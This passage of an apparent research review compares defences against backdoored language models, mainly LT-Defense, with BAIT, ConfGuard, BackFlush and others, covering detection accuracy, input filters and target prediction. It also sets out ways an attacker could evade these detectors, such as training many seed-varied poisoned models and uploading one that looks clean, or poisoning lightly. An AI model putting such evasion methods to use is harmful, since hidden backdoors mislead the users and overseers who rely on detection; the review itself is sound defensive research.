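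Xu, Fang and colleagues designed three attacks to evade their own method. Two target HFR. One puts the backdoor pattern into fewer features of the output vector, so that fewer of them can affect clean sentences. The other adds a term to the training loss that makes the features vary more on clean text. Both lowered HFR, but the attack success rate also fell quickly. The third attack targets ATS, using a loss term that trains the model to give the target token a low score on clean inputs. With a large enough weight on that term, the attack evaded LT-Defense, but its success rate fell considerably.

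*LT-Defense* tests three adaptive attack strategies, which is better than usual practice. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it, and rarely report how much computing it needs. But the three strategies are a weak test because they came from the defence's designers, who have little reason to keep improving an attack that fails.

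Xu, Fang and colleagues add that such attacks are less practical because the attacker must control the training process. That requirement rules out someone who can only add examples to another company's data, but LT-Defense mainly addresses the case where the attacker trains the model and uploads it. POR already requires this control, since the attacker must write a special loss function.

An attacker could also evade HFR without changing the training. LT-Defense missed 6 of the 30 RoBERTa-large models poisoned with NeuBA, and the 30 apparently differed only in their random seeds. An attacker could therefore train several models, compute the HFR of each and upload one that looks normal. At the same rate of misses, ten attempts would yield at least one such model 89% of the time and take about half a day on a consumer graphics card. The attacker would have to estimate the defender's limits,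 but could do so by fine-tuning a few clean models, as the defender does. This assumes that the backdoors work in the six missed models, but Xu, Fang and colleagues do not report results for individual models. The method would also be much less promising with POR, because LT-Defense missed none of the models poisoned that way.

### How intensely the attacker trains

Each attack used the same training settings for all its poisoned models. BToP and NeuBA, for instance, always used 10,000 sentences, the same learning rate and four passes over the data. Results for other detectors suggest that this lack of variation matters a great deal.

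In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base classifiers at three training intensities. Moderate training poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the attack worked 70% of the time. Conservative training poisoned 0.5%, learned more slowly and also stopped at 70%. Aggressive training poisoned 3%, learned five times faster than moderate training and continued for 200 passes through the data. They then tried to detect the backdoors with two trigger searches, PICCOLO and DBS, and with a meta-classifier that uses statistics of a model's weights.

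Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one of them, the meta-classifier's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training ties the backdoor so closely to the exact trigger that testing nearby candidates doesn't help a search find it. Conservative training leaves the backdoor relatively weak, so a search can reach the true trigger without identifying it.

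Neither explanation applies directly to LT-Defense, which does not search for triggers. Aggressive training might even help it, because the model moves further from a clean one. Conservative training is the bigger worry, since the long-tail argument depends on a large amount of poisoned data, and the distortion under BToP was more obvious when the share of poisoned data was higher. An attacker who used as little poisoned data as possible should leave a fainter trace. The 98.1% accuracy therefore applies to backdoors planted with ordinary effort and no attempt to evade detection.

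Yan and colleagues did not test LT-Defense, and nobody else seems to have tested it independently. Xu, Fang and colleagues wrote that they would release their code "upon paper acceptance", but no public repository seems to exist. Abad and colleagues found that about 80% of the defence papers in their survey came with code, and Wei and colleagues released theirs for LMSanitator. Someone could reimplement LT-Defense from the formulas and published thresholds in an afternoon, but reproducing the accuracy figures would require retraining the models.

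### Search-free detection in 2026

Newer methods that avoid searching for triggers mostly disturb a model and examine how it responds. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) start training the suspect model on a new, harmless backdoor and check whether it learns unusually easily, as already backdoored models tend to. Their detection formula compares the suspect's loss with that of a clean model, although they present the method as needing no clean reference model. They support detection with loss curves for Llama-3.2-1B but give no error rates over many models. ICLScan, as summarised by Hasan and Hossain, tests for the same tendency by putting examples of a new backdoor into the prompt. It needs no clean model, but the defender must know what kind of output the attacker wants. Hasan and Hossain's own method feeds a model's answer back to it as the next input, up to ten times,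 until the text drifts towards what the model saw in fine-tuning. This requires only text access and a way to recognise malicious output. It exposed five of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, although only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to a detection. Backdoor samples also made up 80% of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a careful attacker would use. LT-Defense has much better error statistics than BackFlush or the feedback loops, but it needs a clean reference, and Xu, Fang and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

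## Filtering triggered inputs and predicting the attacker's target

LT-Defense doesn't recover triggers, so when it flags a model, the defender still doesn't know which word activates the backdoor. The defender therefore can't scan incoming text for that word or retrain the model to ignore it. Xu, Fang and colleagues provide two tools that work without knowing the trigger. One is a filter that flags inputs containing a trigger, so the defender can keep using a model with a task-agnostic backdoor. The other predicts the output the attacker wants from a task-related backdoor.

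### A filter built from clean examples

Xu, Fang and colleagues call the filter backdoor freezing, although it leaves the model and its backdoor unchanged. It relies on triggered inputs producing different output vectors from clean inputs. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which the LT-Defense paper cites, had already presented a defence based on such differences.

The defender runs 200 clean examples through the model once and stores the output vectors $f_1, \dots, f_n$. The filter then flags a new input $X$ as triggered if

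$$\mathrm{Cos}\big(f_i, F_\theta(X)\big) < \mathrm{Cos}(f_i, f_j) \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

where $\mathrm{Cos}$ is cosine similarity. Taken literally, the rule flags $X$ only if it is less similar to every stored vector than any other stored vector is.

For example, suppose there are three stored vectors of two numbers each (real ones have 768 or 1,024), and that a clean input produces the vector (1, 1) while a triggered one produces (−1, 1).

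| Stored vector | Lowest similarity to another stored vector | Similarity to the clean input | Similarity to the triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0.74 | 0.86 | −0.51 |
| (3, 2) | 0.92 | 0.98 | −0.20 |
| (2, 3) | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The triggered input falls below the limit in all three rows, so the filter flags it. The clean input passes, and would pass even if it exceeded the limit in only one row, which should keep false alarms rare.

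The same strictness makes the filter sensitive to a bad reference example. If one of the 200 stored texts contained the trigger, its vector would be almost identical to that of a new input with the same trigger. The condition would fail for that one vector, and the filter would let the input through.

Zhao and colleagues' measurements of a backdoored BERT support this geometry. Clean sentences had a similarity of 0.69 to each other but only 0.08 to their own triggered versions. In a clean BERT, where the inserted word hardly mattered, sentences had a similarity of 0.97 to their triggered versions. The filter compares a triggered input with other sentences rather than with its own clean version, but this should make little difference. Triggered sentences in the backdoored model had a similarity of 0.99 to each other, so a clean sentence should be about as similar to any of them as to its own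 triggered version.

These are averages, but the filter depends on the lowest similarities among the stored vectors. In a topic classifier, articles about sport and business may produce very different vectors, which would lower the limit and make triggered inputs harder to flag.

Xu, Fang and colleagues say that the long-tailed effect helps the filter by making clean vectors more alike. It probably helps only a little, since these vectors were just slightly more alike in the backdoored BERT than in the clean one. Most of the separation between clean and triggered inputs comes from the attacker, who deliberately sends triggered inputs to a distant point. The filter could therefore work well even if the long-tail argument were wrong.

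### Results on AG News

Xu, Fang and colleagues tested the filter on AG News topic classifiers built from four models (the base and large versions of RoBERTa and BERT), each poisoned in turn by the POR, BToP and NeuBA attacks. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 95% and 100%. They compared the filter with LMSanitator, which monitors outputs for predefined vectors (PVs) found by an earlier search, and with ONION, which removes words that make a sentence improbable.

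| Method | ASR with the defence | Largest loss of accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT-Defense | 0.0–1.6% | 1.66 points | 0.23–0.30 milliseconds per input |
| LMSanitator | 0.0–13.2% | 0.63 points | 1.8–9.2 hours in advance |
| ONION | 36.0–44.9% | 3.87 points | about 1.6 seconds per input |

With the LT-Defense filter, ASR was below 1% in 9 of the 12 cases. LMSanitator did better in two cases and tied in two. LMSanitator's worst result, an ASR of 13.2%, was for RoBERTa-base with NeuBA, probably because its search had missed some of the PVs. A monitor that looks for known attack vectors misses any that are not on its list. The LT-Defense filter avoids this problem because it stores examples of normal outputs instead.

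LMSanitator reduced accuracy on clean text by an average of 0.31 points, compared with 0.56 for LT-Defense. The largest drop for LT-Defense was on BERT-large with POR, where accuracy fell from 91.68% to 90.02%. If this drop comes from flagged clean articles, a service using the filter would lose about 166 correct answers in every 10,000 clean articles. When LMSanitator flags an input, it deletes words until the output looks normal and then classifies what remains. The LT-Defense rule only labels the input as triggered, so the service must decide whether to reject it or pass it to a person.

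ONION is a weak baseline for these attacks. It deletes each word in turn and uses GPT-2, a small language model, to measure the change in the sentence's perplexity, which falls as the sentence becomes more predictable. If perplexity falls by more than a set threshold, ONION removes the word as a possible trigger. Xu, Fang and colleagues followed the official code and set the threshold to 0, so ONION removed any word whose deletion lowered perplexity. This explains the loss of accuracy, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. Zhao and colleagues had similar trouble on AG News, where ONION lowered the ASR of one POR variant from 91% to only 38%.

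ONION is also slow because it rescores the sentence for each deleted word. The LT-Defense filter compares one vector with 200 stored ones, which takes roughly 1/6,000 of the time.

The main gap in this test is that the reference examples and the test articles both came from AG News. A recipe sent to a news classifier contains no trigger, but its output vector might still be unlike all 200 stored ones. Nobody has measured how often the filter would flag such inputs. Xu, Fang and colleagues also give a single figure for each combination of model and attack, and don't show how much the results vary between models.

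An attacker could try to evade the filter by moving triggered vectors closer to clean ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this against their own defence by adding a term to the attacker's loss that reduced the distance between the two. The resulting attacks had a low success rate even with no defence in place. This makes sense, because the attack depends on the classification layer receiving different vectors for triggered and clean inputs. The result is encouraging for the filter, but the experiment covered only BERT-base.

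### Does the filter survive fine-tuning?

Zhao and colleagues object that fine-tuning makes stored output patterns unreliable. Their objection also applies to the filter, which depends on stored vectors. The AG News results do not resolve it, because Xu, Fang and colleagues adapted their models with a form of prompt-tuning, which leaves the pretrained weights frozen. Outputs can still shift under prompt-tuning, but Zhao and colleagues describe a shift caused by changing the weights.

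A simple solution is to compute the reference vectors after fine-tuning by running 200 examples through the finished model. This takes seconds, whereas LMSanitator would have to repeat a search that takes hours.

Recomputing helps only if triggered and clean inputs remain far apart in the fine-tuned model. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the outputs of a BERT model poisoned with POR and fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the triggered reviews still formed a separate cluster. Separation is less certain when fine-tuning has partly erased the backdoor. Their NeuBA model had an ASR of only 35% after fine-tuning on AG News, so it no longer gave many triggered articles the attacker's label. Some of these articles' vectors may lie between the clean and triggered groups, where the filter would be least reliable. The reply is convincing in principle, but it needs testing on fully fine-tuned models.

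A defender who knows the triggers can fine-tune the model for a more permanent fix. Zhao and colleagues insert the triggers they find into training texts, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the model on these texts. On AG News, this reduced ASR to between 1.4% and 3.6% with no loss of accuracy. Their clean model scored 5.6% on the same measure because of ordinary mistakes. LT-Defense does not identify the triggers, so its users must keep the filter running for as long as they use the model.

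### Predicting the attack target

The second tool starts from the tokens that the Abnormal Token Score (ATS) flagged for their unusually high ranks on clean inputs. The defender gives the model one of these tokens and lets it generate text until it stops. If the model has learned the attacker's phrase as a unit, it should generate the rest of the phrase from the first token.

Xu, Fang and colleagues report a match rate between the predicted and true targets, with 1.0 as a perfect score:

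| Attack | Match rate | Example of a target | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | 1.0 | "valuation" | "valuation" |
| AutoPoison (refusal) | 1.0 | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | identical |
| AutoPoison (insertion) | 0.82–0.98 | "at McDonald's" | "The at McDonald's at McDonald's" |
| PoisonPrompt | 0.68 | a list including "a", "the" and "and" | most of the list, plus "honor", "better" and "worst" |

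The paper does not define the match rate precisely. In the PoisonPrompt example, the prediction contains 13 of the 19 different target tokens, or 68%, so the rate may be the share of the target that the method recovers. If so, wrong guesses do not lower it. The prediction also contains five words that are not targets, all apparently labels of the sentiment task or related words. Such words also cause the false alarms in detection.

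Even an imperfect prediction can be useful. A defender who sees the garbled prediction "The at McDonald's at McDonald's" learns who might benefit from the attack and what to look for in the model's answers.

The perfect scores are less impressive because none of these tests includes the hard case, predicting a whole phrase that appears only after a trigger. BToP's target is a single token, so once ATS has flagged "valuation" there is nothing left to predict. AutoPoison's targets are longer, but they appear without any trigger.

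### BAIT: trying every first token

The detector BAIT addresses this hard case. Shen, Cheng and colleagues argue in *BAIT* (2025) that an attacker can hide the link between the trigger and the target, but not the links between the target's own tokens. Training on many copies of one phrase teaches the model that each token in the phrase follows the one before it, even when the trigger is absent.

They derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the expected probability that the model produces the $t$-th token of the target, given the earlier target tokens and an arbitrary prompt. Then, from the second token onwards,

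$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of training examples the attacker poisoned, $m$ is the length of the target in tokens, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The expected probability is $\alpha$ for the full target on a triggered prompt and $\beta$ for the correct answer on a clean prompt.

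The second term in the denominator is tiny because the chance of a clean text continuing with the target's next token is spread over the whole vocabulary. The bound is therefore close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$ and hardly depends on the amount of poisoned data. For a Llama-3 model with 1% poisoned data, $\alpha = 0.8$ and a target of 10 tokens, the bound is still 0.78 at the last token.

The assumption of an even spread is weakest when the target starts with common words. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Over 20 ordinary prompts, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have", so always choosing the most likely token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT handles such cases by looking one step ahead. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are"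 had only 0.17.

The bound also helps explain why the LT-Defense predictor works, since BAIT and LT-Defense both let the model complete the attacker's phrase. The bound doesn't cover the first token, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary, whereas LT-Defense depends on ATS to find a starting point. Since ATS can miss common tokens, LT-Defense might not find the first token of a target that begins with "We".

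Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested BAIT on eight main architectures, including models with 70 billion parameters. Five adapted trigger searches reached an average AUC of about 0.61, compared with BAIT's 0.98. They also compared recovered and true targets for 20 poisoned models using BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording on which identical texts score 1. BAIT averaged over 0.8, and the best trigger search about 0.2.

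BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but no clean reference model. Its main drawback is scan time, which averaged 13 minutes in the main comparison and reached 95 minutes for a model with 27 billion parameters and a large vocabulary. LT-Defense takes seconds, but it was tested on far smaller models. A defender could perhaps combine the two by starting BAIT's search with the tokens that ATS ranks as most abnormal, which might shorten many scans without giving up the full search.

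### ConfGuard: watching for unusual certainty

A defender can also look for the attacker's phrase while the model is generating it. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same imbalance in the training data as LT-Defense. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and trains for three passes, the model trains on the target 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times. This repetition should make the model unusually confident when it generates the target, so ConfGuard looks for that confidence, whereas LT-Defense looks for the effect of the repetition on clean outputs.

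The filter counts consecutive tokens that the model gives a probability above 99%. It resets the count at any less certain token and stops the answer when the count reaches ten. Ordinary text seldom reaches ten because several words could often come next. In one example, a harmless answer beginning "I don't have any idea" resets the count at "any".

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets and five attacks. Averaged over the attacks, it detected between 94% and nearly 100% of backdoored outputs, and it increased response time by only 0.4%. They also ran ONION on one of the models, where it detected between 4% and 20%. Many of the attacks used a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, so ONION had no single odd word to remove.

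False alarms are the main weakness. Their average rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.6% depending on the model and dataset, and was highest for Qwen on a set of common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was confident in its answers because it had already been trained on similar questions. Quotations and standard legal wording might also cause false alarms.

ConfGuard also cannot detect a target shorter than its ten-token window unless the surrounding tokens have equally high probabilities. It would miss BToP's "valuation" and probably "at McDonald's", both of which LT-Defense can find by their ranks. However, ConfGuard needs neither a clean model nor reference examples, and it works through any service that reveals the probability of each generated token.
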